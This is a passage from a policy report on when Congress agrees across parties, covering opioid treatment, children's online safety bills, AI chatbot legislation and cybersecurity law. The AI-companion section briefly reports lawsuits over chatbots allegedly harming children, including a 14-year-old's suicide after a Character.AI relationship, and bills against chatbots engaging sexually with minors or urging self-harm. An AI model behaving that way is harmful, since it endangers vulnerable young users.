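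The press described the crack and opioid epidemics differently. *Criminal Justice or Public Health* (Shachar, Wise and colleagues, 2019) compared word frequencies in newspaper articles on crack from 1988–89 and on opioids from 2016–17. Articles on opioids were more likely to use medical terms than criminal justice terms, while the reverse was true of articles on crack.

To check whether reporters had simply become more sympathetic to drug users in general over those three decades, the researchers also examined articles on methamphetamine from 1992–93 and on heroin in all three periods. They concluded that a general change in how the press wrote about drugs could not explain the whole difference, and that users' race and the drug's legality may both have mattered.

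Race and legality are hard to separate because they changed together. Many opioid users began with a legal prescription, and the press mostly showed white users. In Pennsylvania, 94% of the opioid users in news stories were white in 2014, up from 44% in 1988.

Kim, Morgan and Nyhan (2021), in *Treatment Versus Punishment*, compared drug deaths in each House district with the drug bills its representative sponsored or cosponsored the next year. Representatives tended to back more treatment bills after more deaths. This relationship was stronger for opioid deaths than for cocaine deaths, and for white victims than for Black victims. Deaths had no significant relationship with support for punitive bills.

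### Experiments on blame and race

News coverage can't show whether sympathy or race changed people's minds, because the stories about white users were also more sympathetic. *The Political Effects of Opioid Addiction Frames*, by Raychaudhuri, Mendelberg and McDonough, tested the two separately in an experiment with 1,517 white adults in July 2020. Some participants read no story, and the rest read one of four versions of a news story about a man named Mike, who was either white or Black. In the sympathetic versions, drug companies were to blame and Mike had obtained his first opioids legally. In the unsympathetic versions, patients had been careless and he had obtained them illegally.

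Reading the sympathetic story raised support for treatment over arrest by 21 points when Mike was white and 13 points when he was Black, compared with reading nothing. This gap came mostly from people who held negative views of Black Americans, and it did not depend consistently on party. The unsympathetic stories had no effect on policy views, probably because one story could not undo years of more sympathetic coverage.

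Sympathy had less effect on people's willingness to pay taxes for treatment. The story about a Black user raised it by 5 points, while the story about a white user had no clear effect. Most people in every group remained unwilling.

Race mattered less in an experiment within De Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson's survey. Respondents read about a drug user whose race, sex, home area and first opioid varied at random. The user's race had no effect on support for treatment spending among respondents overall, but when the user was Black, Black respondents were 4 points more supportive and white respondents were 2 points less supportive.

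Differences between the two experiments may explain the results. The stories about Mike said which racial group the crisis affected most and were set in a rural town or an inner city, while the other experiment changed only a name and a photograph of hands. People who read about Mike also chose between treatment and arrest, while those in the other experiment chose a level of spending.

The user's first drug had a clearer effect on blame. Respondents blamed people who started on OxyContin 5 to 10 points less than people who started on heroin, including when the OxyContin was illegal. A connection to a medical product seems to reduce blame even when no doctor prescribed it. This effect may not last, since many newer users never had a prescription.

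### Why both parties voted for treatment

The experiments help explain public support for treatment, but members of Congress had their own reasons. One was that people were dying of overdoses in districts held by both parties. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, who led the 2016 bill in the Senate, both represented states with many overdose deaths.

However, local deaths don't determine how representatives respond. Crack also killed people in many districts, and representatives of that period were more likely to introduce punitive bills. The geographic spread of opioid deaths probably explains why members of both parties wanted a law, while the framing of users as patients and the race of the perceived victims help explain why they chose treatment.

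Both parties could blame drug makers, and Republican and Democratic attorneys general sued them together. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and three large distributors settled with states and local governments for up to $26 billion. But most of these lawsuits came after 2016, so they can't explain the first vote.

Congress was also slow to confront the industry. Three months before the recovery act became law, Congress made it harder for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to halt distributors' suspicious opioid shipments. The industry had lobbied for the change, and neither chamber held a recorded vote. This was the kind of bipartisanship Jochim describes on tobacco subsidies, in which the parties agree because only one side of the issue is organized.

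The recovery act authorized public spending on treatment without charging any industry for it or threatening anyone's business. Doctors, patients' families, police and treatment providers all had reasons to support it. Because the act had no organized opponents, neither party had much to gain by voting no. The lack of opposition explains the near-unanimous votes better than the framing of addiction as a disease does. It also implies that agreement should weaken wherever treatment becomes expensive or imposes a burden on someone.

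### Who pays and where the clinic goes

A survey of about 2,000 adults in August and September 2018 supports that prediction. De Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson (2019), in *Concentrated Burdens*, asked whether people would support a new treatment clinic either two miles or a quarter of a mile from their home. They also described a $100 million state treatment program under which some taxpayers would pay $55 more and others $5 more. Half the respondents were told that people with above-average incomes would pay the higher amount, and the rest were told that people in areas with above-average opioid use would. The *Supplementary Appendix for “Concentrated Burdens”* gives the results by party.

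| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic two miles away | 63% | 39% | 24 points |
| Clinic a quarter of a mile away | 49% | 24% | 25 points |
| Program, higher tax on higher incomes | 69% | 42% | 28 points |
| Program, higher tax where opioid use is high | 51% | 36% | 15 points |

Respondents could also answer that they neither supported nor opposed a proposal, so low support among Republicans doesn't mean that most of them opposed it. Still, respondents from the two parties differed far more over these proposals than members of Congress did over the SUPPORT Act, which passed around the time of the survey.

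Moving the clinic closer reduced support by about 15 points in both parties, so the gap between them did not change. Democrats and Republicans can therefore share objections to a remedy as well as support for it. These objections matter because methadone treatment can require daily visits for the first 90 days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), so a distant clinic is of little use to many patients.

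Self-interest also divided Republicans. When the higher tax depended on income, the party gap was 37 points among people with above-median incomes but only 16 points among people below the median.

The same dispute over public spending divides Congress on Medicaid. The Affordable Care Act offered states federal money to extend Medicaid to more low-income adults, many of whom used it for addiction treatment. The Argument's *How the opioid crisis turned places Republican* cites a study that found an 11% lower rate of heroin-related deaths in states that accepted the money, though those states may have differed in other ways.

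In 2017 House Republicans voted to roll back the Medicaid expansion without a single Democratic vote. Senate leaders then offered $45 billion for opioid treatment to win over Portman and Capito, who represented hard-hit states, but the Senate rejected the bill. In 2025 Republicans, again without Democratic votes, cut projected federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years. They exempted people with addictions from a new work requirement, so the view of addiction as a disease may have influenced the details of the law without changing the parties' positions on spending.

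*The Politics of the Opioid Epidemic* (Moffitt 2020) summarizes research showing that Republican-led states used Medicaid to pay for opioid addiction treatment while the national party opposed expanding the program.

### Needle exchange and supervised use

Needle exchanges give clean syringes to people who inject drugs, which reduces the spread of HIV. Viewing addiction as a disease offers some support for these exchanges, since doctors also protect patients who can't yet stop using. But opponents see them as government programs that help people break the law.

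An emergency can overcome that objection. In 2015 Governor Mike Pence of Indiana, a conservative Republican, allowed a needle exchange in rural Scott County during an HIV outbreak among people who injected painkillers. Late that year a Republican Congress let federal money pay for the staff and other costs of such programs, but not the needles. Success later made the exchange look unnecessary, as it had the Year 2000 repairs. In 2021, with the outbreak under control, the county's commissioners voted to close the exchange.

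In West Virginia, by contrast, the Republican legislature tightened the rules for needle exchanges in 2021, during an HIV outbreak in Charleston. The city was still dealing with the outbreak when it voted in local elections the next year (Willingham, 2022, *‘There’s so much unchecked pain’*).

Supervised sites, where people take illegal drugs while staff stand by to reverse overdoses, have even less support. New York City and Rhode Island have allowed them, but California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a trial in 2022. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the main federal addiction agency to stop funding "harm reduction" programs, which include both approaches. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 his administration was also cutting other programs meant to prevent overdoses.

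### Penalties for fentanyl

Treating addiction as a disease excuses users more easily than sellers. Many states have passed drug-induced homicide laws, which hold people criminally responsible for a death caused by drugs they supplied. Gannon, Gonsalves and colleagues call these laws a prominent feature of modern American drug policy in *Anti-Latine bias and drug-induced homicide law support* (2026). Some sellers are addicted themselves, so the line between patient and criminal is often unclear.

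Small changes to the fentanyl molecule create new drugs, so in 2018 the DEA temporarily banned the whole class of related substances. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 made the ban permanent and set a ten-year minimum sentence for trafficking 100 grams or more of a mixture that contains one of these substances.

Supporters argued that traffickers could otherwise evade the law by altering the molecule. Opponents objected to the mandatory sentences and to banning untested substances, some of which might be harmless or medically useful. The Biden administration had favored a permanent ban with fewer mandatory sentences, so the disagreement was mostly about punishment.

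In the House vote of February 2025, 98 of 205 Democrats and all but one Republican voted yes. An earlier version in 2023 had won only 74 Democratic votes, so the party was moving toward tougher penalties. In *How race makes us less punitive on opioid policy*, an interview with Grossmann (2024), Raychaudhuri had warned that policy could turn punitive as deaths rose among Black and Native Americans. The vote fits her warning but is weak evidence for it, because the source of the drugs had also changed. Purdue was an American company that states could sue, while most fentanyl came from Mexican cartels using Chinese chemicals.

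The class ban also covers only variants of fentanyl. In the first months of 2026, one laboratory identified 23 new drugs, nearly as many as in all of 2025. One drug it was tracking, cychlorphine, is an opioid up to ten times as strong as fentanyl. It belongs to a different chemical family, so the ban does not cover it.

In 2025 Trump increasingly treated fentanyl as a security threat. He cited it to justify tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, and in December he declared it a weapon of mass destruction. In September the military began attacking boats that officials said were carrying drugs. In October the Senate voted 48–51 against a measure to bar these attacks unless Congress approved them. Of the senators who voted, 46 of 47 Democrats and 2 of 52 Republicans supported the measure, a gap of about 94 percentage points. Senators could accept that fentanyl was deadly and still doubt that sinking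 boats in the Caribbean would help, because most fentanyl enters the United States by land from Mexico.

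## Children's online safety: agreement on the harm, division over the law

Few Americans blame children for what happens to them online, though many blame adults for becoming addicted to opioids. Republicans and Democrats agree that children need protection online, but they have argued for more than four years about what platforms should have to do. In 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make platforms such as Instagram and TikTok legally responsible for designs that harm minors, but it still wasn't law at the end of November 2026.

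### From the 1998 privacy law to KOSA

In October 1998 Congress put two laws about children and the internet into the same spending package. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which is still in force, requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Child Online Protection Act made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material considered harmful to them. Courts blocked the second law because it also restricted adults' speech, and it never took effect.

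COPPA has two large gaps. It gives teenagers no protection, and a general-audience website has duties only if it actually knows that a user is under 13. A site that accepts whatever birth date a child types can usually claim not to know.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. The next year Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). In the Congressional Record (2024), Blackburn traces the bill to a series of hearings on the platforms.

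### How the duty of care works

KOSA's central provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Suppose a video app keeps recommending extreme dieting videos to a 14-year-old who has watched a few fitness clips. The Senate bill would cover the app because minors use it, and would also cover online games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors are likely to use.

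The company would next have to consider whether one of its design features contributes to a harm on the bill's list. According to the Congressional Research Service's analysis, *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the list includes eating disorders, suicidal behavior, sexual exploitation, drug sales and compulsive use. Depression and anxiety count only if a doctor could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use.

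Eating disorders are on the list, so the company would have to use "reasonable care" in designing its recommendations. It might limit how often the app suggests dieting videos to minors. If it did nothing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, could take it to court. The company could defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable. The duty applies to what the app recommends, and under the 2024 text the girl could still search for dieting videos herself.

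### A Senate vote and a House rewrite

The Senate passed KOSA on July 30, 2024, together with an update to COPPA. The only no votes came from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and two Republicans, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah (Axios, 2024).

The bill did less well in the House. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the Energy and Commerce Committee cancelled a June meeting to consider KOSA and a broader privacy bill. The committee approved an amended KOSA in September. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported its aim but worried about its effect on free speech, and other Republicans feared that a Democratic administration could use the duty of care against conservative views. The House didn't vote on the bill, even after Elon Musk endorsed it in the last weeks of the session. As with genetic discrimination, a few leaders were able to keep a popular bill off the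 floor.

On March 5, 2026, the House committee approved the KIDS Act, a package that included KOSA without the duty of care. The vote followed party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair, and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, then agreed on a new version, which the full House passed on June 29.

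| Vote | Tally | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes | Party gap | Bipartisan vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, KOSA, July 2024 | 91–3 | All but 1 | All but 2 | 2 to 3 points | Yes |
| House, KIDS Act, June 2026 | 267–117 | 104 of 189 (55%) | 162 of 194 (84%) | About 28 points | Yes |

Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* gives the House party totals, which leave one yes vote unaccounted for. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires support from two-thirds of those voting, so the bill passed with only 11 votes to spare.

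The revisions between March and June help show what had divided the parties. Bernard (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the new text stopped overriding stronger state laws and made it harder for platforms to claim they didn't know a user's age. It also added the update to COPPA. Neither version had a duty of care, which means many House Democrats were willing to vote for a bill without one. But Pallone's endorsement was also a party cue and may have mattered as much as the changes.

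The 28-point gap is hard to interpret because those who voted against the bill had opposite motives. Some critics thought it was too weak, and others thought it threatened privacy and free speech. Blumenthal called the bill "dead in the Senate," according to Straight Arrow News' *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*.

In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA with the duty of care restored. Blackburn told the committee that the bill had 75 cosponsors, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported. That is well over the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. But a regular vote takes floor time that leaders prefer to use for other business, and on September 30 Blumenthal tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent instead. Paul objected, and a single objection blocks that procedure.

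By November 30, KOSA had still not received a full Senate vote, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. If they fail, the bill will die when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and will have to go through committee again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which Blumenthal thinks will help the Senate version. He will also lose his Republican partner, Blackburn, who is leaving to become governor of Tennessee.

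### Why children unite the parties

Voters often hold adults responsible for their own choices, as about half of respondents did in the 2019 survey on opioid addiction. But an 11-year-old is too young to sign a contract, so it is hard to argue that she accepted the risks of an app.

Bereaved parents have also organized across party lines. Tammy Rodriguez of Connecticut began campaigning after her 11-year-old daughter, Selena, died in 2021. Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) describes a coalition of parents from across the ideological spectrum. Senators gain little with either party's voters by refusing to meet such parents.

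Both parties distrust the companies, though partly for different reasons. Democrats mostly accuse them of putting profit ahead of safety. Many Republicans share that complaint and also believe platforms suppress conservative opinions. Blackburn's draft AI bill of March 2026 addressed both concerns. According to Mondaq, it incorporated KOSA and required audits of some AI systems for discrimination based on political views.

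This distrust helps the parties agree on the harm, but it makes it harder to write a law that addresses it. A Republican who thinks platforms remove too much conservative speech has reason to fear a law that gives them another excuse to remove it.

The industry is divided as well. Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed KOSA, while NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has fought it and many similar state laws. Jochim's account would predict that a party can side with the parents without losing the support of every technology company.

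### Who decides what is harmful

KOSA's sponsors say the duty of care regulates product features, such as autoplay or recommendations, and leaves users free to say what they like. Their best argument is that companies design these features and can change them, while parents can't see how they work.

Opponents answer that a recommendation system can't be separated from the material it recommends. A company can't easily tell which videos about depression or gender identity will harm a particular teenager. If it can be sued for guessing wrong, the easiest precaution is to show minors fewer of all these videos, including those that would help them.

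Critics on the left fear that officials would use the law against LGBTQ material. A state attorney general who believes that videos about being transgender cause anxiety could demand that a platform hide them. In early 2024 the sponsors responded by letting only the FTC enforce the duty of care, and several national LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD, dropped their opposition. But presidents appoint the FTC's members, and Wyden warned that a future administration could pressure companies to "censor gay, trans and reproductive health information," as NewsNation's *These 3 senators voted against children online safety bills* reported. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted for the bill in committee in August 2026 but said he still worried that officials might use it against LGBTQ young people.

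On the right, Lee said KOSA opened the door to "political censorship by the federal government," and Paul argues that it would make companies moderate content at the government's direction. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both the Senate and House bills. These critics disagree about which speech is at risk, but they all fear that the other side will one day run the agency.

### Age checks

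Both versions of KOSA state that they don't require platforms to verify ages. But much of their protection applies only when a platform knows that a user is a minor, so its reach depends heavily on the definition of "know."

A girl might give her age as 19 but post pictures of her eighth-grade graduation. The House's KOSA uses a "should have known" standard, so the platform could be liable if a reasonably careful company would have realized she was a minor. Under the "willful disregard" standard of the March text, the government would probably have to prove that the company strongly suspected she was a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that this is much harder to prove.

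A company that wants to avoid liability can apply the protections to everyone or find out who is a minor. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in a post on Techdirt that many companies will choose to check everyone's age. Adults would then have to hand over an identity document or a face scan, and some people would stop using sites where they now speak anonymously.

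Supporters of age checks reply that a rule for minors does little if children can claim to be adults. Lee and his fellow Utah Republican John Curtis are sponsoring the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography sites verify ages. The House put a version of it in the KIDS Act, with a rule that sites may collect and keep only the data strictly necessary for the check. In the Senate, the bill failed to advance in August because the Commerce Committee lacked a quorum.

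The Senate's KOSA defers the problem by ordering a study of whether a phone or operating system could verify age. A phone might then send an app only confirmation that its owner is under 17, without a name. Fewer companies would hold identity documents, but a few makers of phones and operating systems could control other companies' age checks.

### State laws and lawsuits

The fight over preemption is mainly between technology companies and state officials. The House's March bill would have overridden state laws on the same subjects. The June version sets a minimum, so states could still give parents more control over their children's accounts than federal law requires. Companies and their allies argue that dozens of different state laws would raise costs and confuse users. State officials answer that they have acted while Congress has not, and that a weak federal law could undo their work.

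On November 3, 2026, 45 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to pass the Senate's version of KOSA and preserve states' power to pass stricter laws. Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee led the effort, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. The signers include both Alabama and California, according to WGMD's *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Effort*. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the White House and Blackburn have also discussed trading KOSA for limits on state AI laws, which makes many child safety groups uneasy.

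Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so families and states have sued over the design of the products instead. The House bill is written to preserve state product liability law, but critics fear it would still make these suits harder to win. A company could, for example, tell a jury that it had followed every federal rule.

Supporters of lawsuits argue that parents shouldn't have to wait for a regulator to act. Blumenthal has introduced a bipartisan bill that would let families go to court even if they had agreed to private arbitration. Opponents worry that the threat of large damages would make companies remove lawful speech or drop useful features. The parties divided differently over Year 2000 lawsuits, which Republicans wanted to limit and most Democrats at first did not. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is the only cosponsor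 of a bill by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would let people sue AI developers for harm.

Each party is split internally. Among Republicans, Blackburn and Hawley favor strong duties on companies, and Paul opposes them. Among Democrats, Blumenthal rejected the House bill as too weak, Pallone helped to write it, and Wyden voted against even the Senate's version.

### What the evidence shows

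In his *Statement on Senate Passage of the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act* (2024), President Biden said there was "undeniable evidence" that social media contributes to the mental health crisis among young people, but researchers agree on this much less than he implied.

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's staged opening to American colleges from 2004 to 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges still waiting. National trends would have affected both groups, so they can't easily explain a difference between them. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health got worse by about a fifth as much as it typically does after a job loss. But nearly all of these students were adults using a simple website on a computer,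 so the effect on a 13-year-old with a phone could be larger or smaller.

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reached a less alarming conclusion in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019). Screen use and well-being can each be measured in many reasonable ways, and the choice can change the result, so they ran thousands of analyses on surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Those who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about −0.06. The figure combines social media with television, games and other screens, and it can't establish causation.

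Both studies could be right, because if an app seriously harmed 1% of its users and left the rest unaffected, the average would barely move. KOSA also covers sexual exploitation and drug sales, and the case for preventing those doesn't depend on how apps affect the average teenager's mood. The House list keeps these less disputed harms and leaves out eating disorders, depression, anxiety and suicidal behavior. That makes the House bill easier to defend on the evidence but removes much of what the bereaved parents asked for.

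### Courts and the Meta settlement

Court rulings have made some remedies more legally secure than others. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages, ruling that it didn't burden adults' speech more than necessary. Some lower courts have struck down limits on minors' access to ordinary platforms, where most of the material is legal for children. Other courts have found that certain limits on design features don't restrict speech. A rule about autoplay may therefore be easier to defend in court than a rule about videos on depression.

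States have also won changes by suing. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay most states up to about $17 billion and to restrict minors' use of Facebook and Instagram. It also agreed to do more to find users under 18, although the attorneys general who negotiated the settlement are backing a federal bill that doesn't require age checks. The settlement covers only Meta and still needs a court's approval.

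### AI companions and the GUARD Act

An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates friendship or romance. Lawyers have filed at least 75 suits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). One concerned the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Character.AI settled with his family and several others in January 2026.

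Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to an announcement from Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* lists 12 cosponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans. Blumenthal is one of them, and so is Lee, who voted against KOSA.

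Lee's support suggests that agreement is easier on chatbots than on social media. KOSA would make a company judge the effect of other people's posts, while the GUARD Act bans a particular product and regulates the words a company's own software produces. A senator who fears censorship may find the second kind of law less threatening.

But the bill goes further than KOSA on age checks. Companies would have to freeze every account until its owner proved their age, for example with a government document or a face scan. EFF warns that every conversation with a chatbot could then be traced to a verified identity. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, so a leak could do more damage than one from most websites. Reason points out that AU10TIX, which checks identities for TikTok, Uber and X, left personal information exposed for more than a year. The bill's supporters have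 a strong argument that a ban on AI companions for minors would be almost useless if a 13-year-old could get around it by typing a false birth date.

Other bills ask for less:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Parental controls and privacy protections | Approved in committee, August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey (D) | A default 30-day limit on keeping minors' data | Approved in committee, August 2026 |
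| SAFE KIDS Act | Curtis (R), Schiff (D) | Federal rules on chatbot safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced June 2026 |
| Companion chatbot bill | Kim (D), Husted (R) | Parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children | Introduced July 2026 |

Even parental controls have critics. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects that families should be able to set their own rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) favors parental tools but argues that age verification and bans have already failed on social media. She also warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce conflicting rules.

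Some of those state bills require little. NPR found that technology companies had helped draft many of them, and that several laws enacted in 2026 exempt most popular chatbots. Legislators of both parties can support such a law without burdening the largest companies, so a lopsided vote for it is weak evidence that they would agree on one the industry opposed.

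## Cybersecurity and chip exports: a foreign adversary as common ground

The Kids Online Safety Act stalled partly because each party feared what the other would do with the new powers. A foreign adversary can ease that fear, because both parties can aim the law at someone outside American politics. Since 2012 Congress has passed several laws against cyberattacks. In late 2026 leaders of both parties wanted to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, although a Republican president had approved some sales. But even with a shared enemy, Congress did not set security standards for American companies, and one of the cybersecurity laws lapsed.

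### What an adversary changes

Foreign hackers and spies have no votes or donations to offer, so neither party gains by defending them, though a party might gain by siding with one of the organized groups in Jochim's account. American companies may still object to the measures meant to stop the hackers and spies.

Different committees also handle this hazard. Senators Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, led the Senate Intelligence Committee when they wrote the 2015 bill on sharing information about cyberattacks. That committee does much of its work in private. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee chip exports, and both deal with sanctions and trade with hostile countries.

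Supporters can then try to attach their bill to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. When negotiators write the final text, they can add bills that would never get floor time alone. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump will have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, but large majorities of both parties overrode him.

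### The bill that failed in 2012

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 dealt mainly with private companies that run power grids, pipelines and water systems. If a utility neglects security, much of the harm falls on the hospitals and factories that lose power. The utility therefore has less reason to spend enough on prevention than most owners of computers with the Year 2000 fault, who would have borne much of the harm themselves.

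The sponsors, Joseph Lieberman, an independent who sat with the Democrats, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, first proposed mandatory minimum standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected, and John McCain and other Republicans made clear they would block the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber-security measure fails to pass in Senate* (2012). The sponsors then made the standards voluntary and added protection from lawsuits. The Chamber still objected that the government would be too involved in writing the standards, as Congressional Digest reported, and predicted that they would soon become mandatory.

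On July 26 the Senate voted 84–11 to take up the bill. A week later, a vote to end debate got 52 of the 60 votes it needed. Power Magazine reported that 40 Republicans and six Democrats voted no. Two Republicans were absent, so the party gap was

**100 × | 47/53 − 5/45 | ≈ 78 points**

with the two independents counted as Democrats. The true division was probably slightly wider. Rosenzweig (2012), in *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, thought he heard the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, vote no, which would have let Reid ask the Senate to vote again. Reid brought the bill back in November, and it failed 51–47.

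The director of the National Security Agency and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had both sent senators letters of warning before the August vote. The parties also agreed on much of the remedy. Baker (2012), in *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill?*, estimated that the Obama administration, most Senate Republicans and a bipartisan majority of the House had all endorsed about two-thirds of the bill's basic ideas. Baker, a former Homeland Security official, put much of the blame for the bill's failure on the Chamber.

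Democrats in turn objected to the Republican alternative. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Cybersecurity Legislation Vote* said the House's information-sharing bill threatened personal privacy and did nothing to protect critical infrastructure.

### The laws that passed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 built on an idea the Chamber had supported in 2012. If a bank discovers that an attacker is using a particular file and internet address to break into its network, it can pass on those details so that other banks can block the attack before it reaches them. But the bank's lawyers may worry that customers will sue, regulators will treat contact between competitors as collusion, or reporters will obtain whatever the bank tells the government. The act protects companies against all three, as the Center for a New American Security explains in *The Case for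 Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Sharing is voluntary, much as it was under the 1998 law on Year 2000 information.

In 2018 Congress turned an office of the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency could advise companies and help them after an attack, but Congress gave it no general power to set security standards for them.

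The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report a serious attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. These requirements take effect once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has written detailed rules.

| Vote | Tally | Party gap | Bipartisan vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act, Senate, to take up the bill, July 2012 | 84–11 | At most about 26 points | Yes |
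| Cybersecurity Act, Senate, to end debate, August 2012 | 52–46 | About 78 points | No |
| Information-sharing act, Senate, October 2015 | 74–21 | About 20 points | Yes |
| Act creating the agency, both chambers, 2018 | No recorded vote | – | – |
| Incident-reporting act, Senate, March 2022 | No recorded vote | – | – |

In 2015, 31 of 46 Democrats and 43 of 49 Republicans voted yes. Many opponents were Democrats worried about privacy, including Ron Wyden. The 2015 and 2022 measures both became law as part of large spending packages, so the final votes are a poor measure of support for them.

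### The threat or the lighter burden

The two votes in the summer of 2012 are the best evidence that the burden on companies mattered more than the threat. Most Republicans voted to debate the bill, then blocked it a week later, on August 2. The threat had not changed, but business groups opposed the bill. Republicans later supported an information-sharing law that gave companies legal protection and required nothing of them.

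The threat had also become more visible by 2015. North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures in late 2014, and in June 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of federal workers. Republicans had taken control of the Senate, so they were no longer voting on a Democratic majority's bill. These changes may have helped, but Baker's estimate suggests that an information-sharing bill separate from the standards could have won broad support in 2012.

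The 2022 law is harder to explain by burden alone, because it makes reporting mandatory. A ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 and caused fuel shortages in the Southeast, and the Senate passed the reporting bill days after Russia invaded Ukraine. These events probably made senators more willing to accept a modest requirement. But filing a report costs much less than rebuilding a plant's control system, and Congress still has not passed general security standards like those in the original 2012 bill.

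### When the dispute is about Americans

Election disinformation drew the new agency into a domestic political dispute. It first worked on foreign influence campaigns, such as Russia's in 2016. But Americans also made false claims about elections, and many of them supported one of the parties. In November 2020 Trump fired the agency's first director, Christopher Krebs, after it published a statement calling that month's election the most secure in American history.

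Republicans later accused the agency of pressing social media companies to remove conservative speech. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is angry about the agency's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Defenders say officials may warn a company about a false claim and let it decide what to do. Critics answer that a company might not feel free to ignore the government that regulates it.

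Paul has extended this dispute to the information-sharing law, which doesn't deal with content moderation. He says he will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment barring officials from pressing platforms to restrict speech. The law and the agency share the initials CISA, and Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the two.

### The lapse of the information-sharing law

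Congress gave the 2015 act a ten-year limit. The act expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and the bill that ended the shutdown restored it on November 12, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reported. It lapsed again for several days until a spending law renewed it on February 3, 2026. In September Congress extended it to December 11.

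Support for a longer renewal is unusually broad. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved one in 2025. The Trump administration also wants one, according to its national cyber director in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). Thirty-five business associations, including the Chamber, support one as well. But Paul has refused to let a long-term extension advance, much as House chairmen held up the bill on genetic discrimination.

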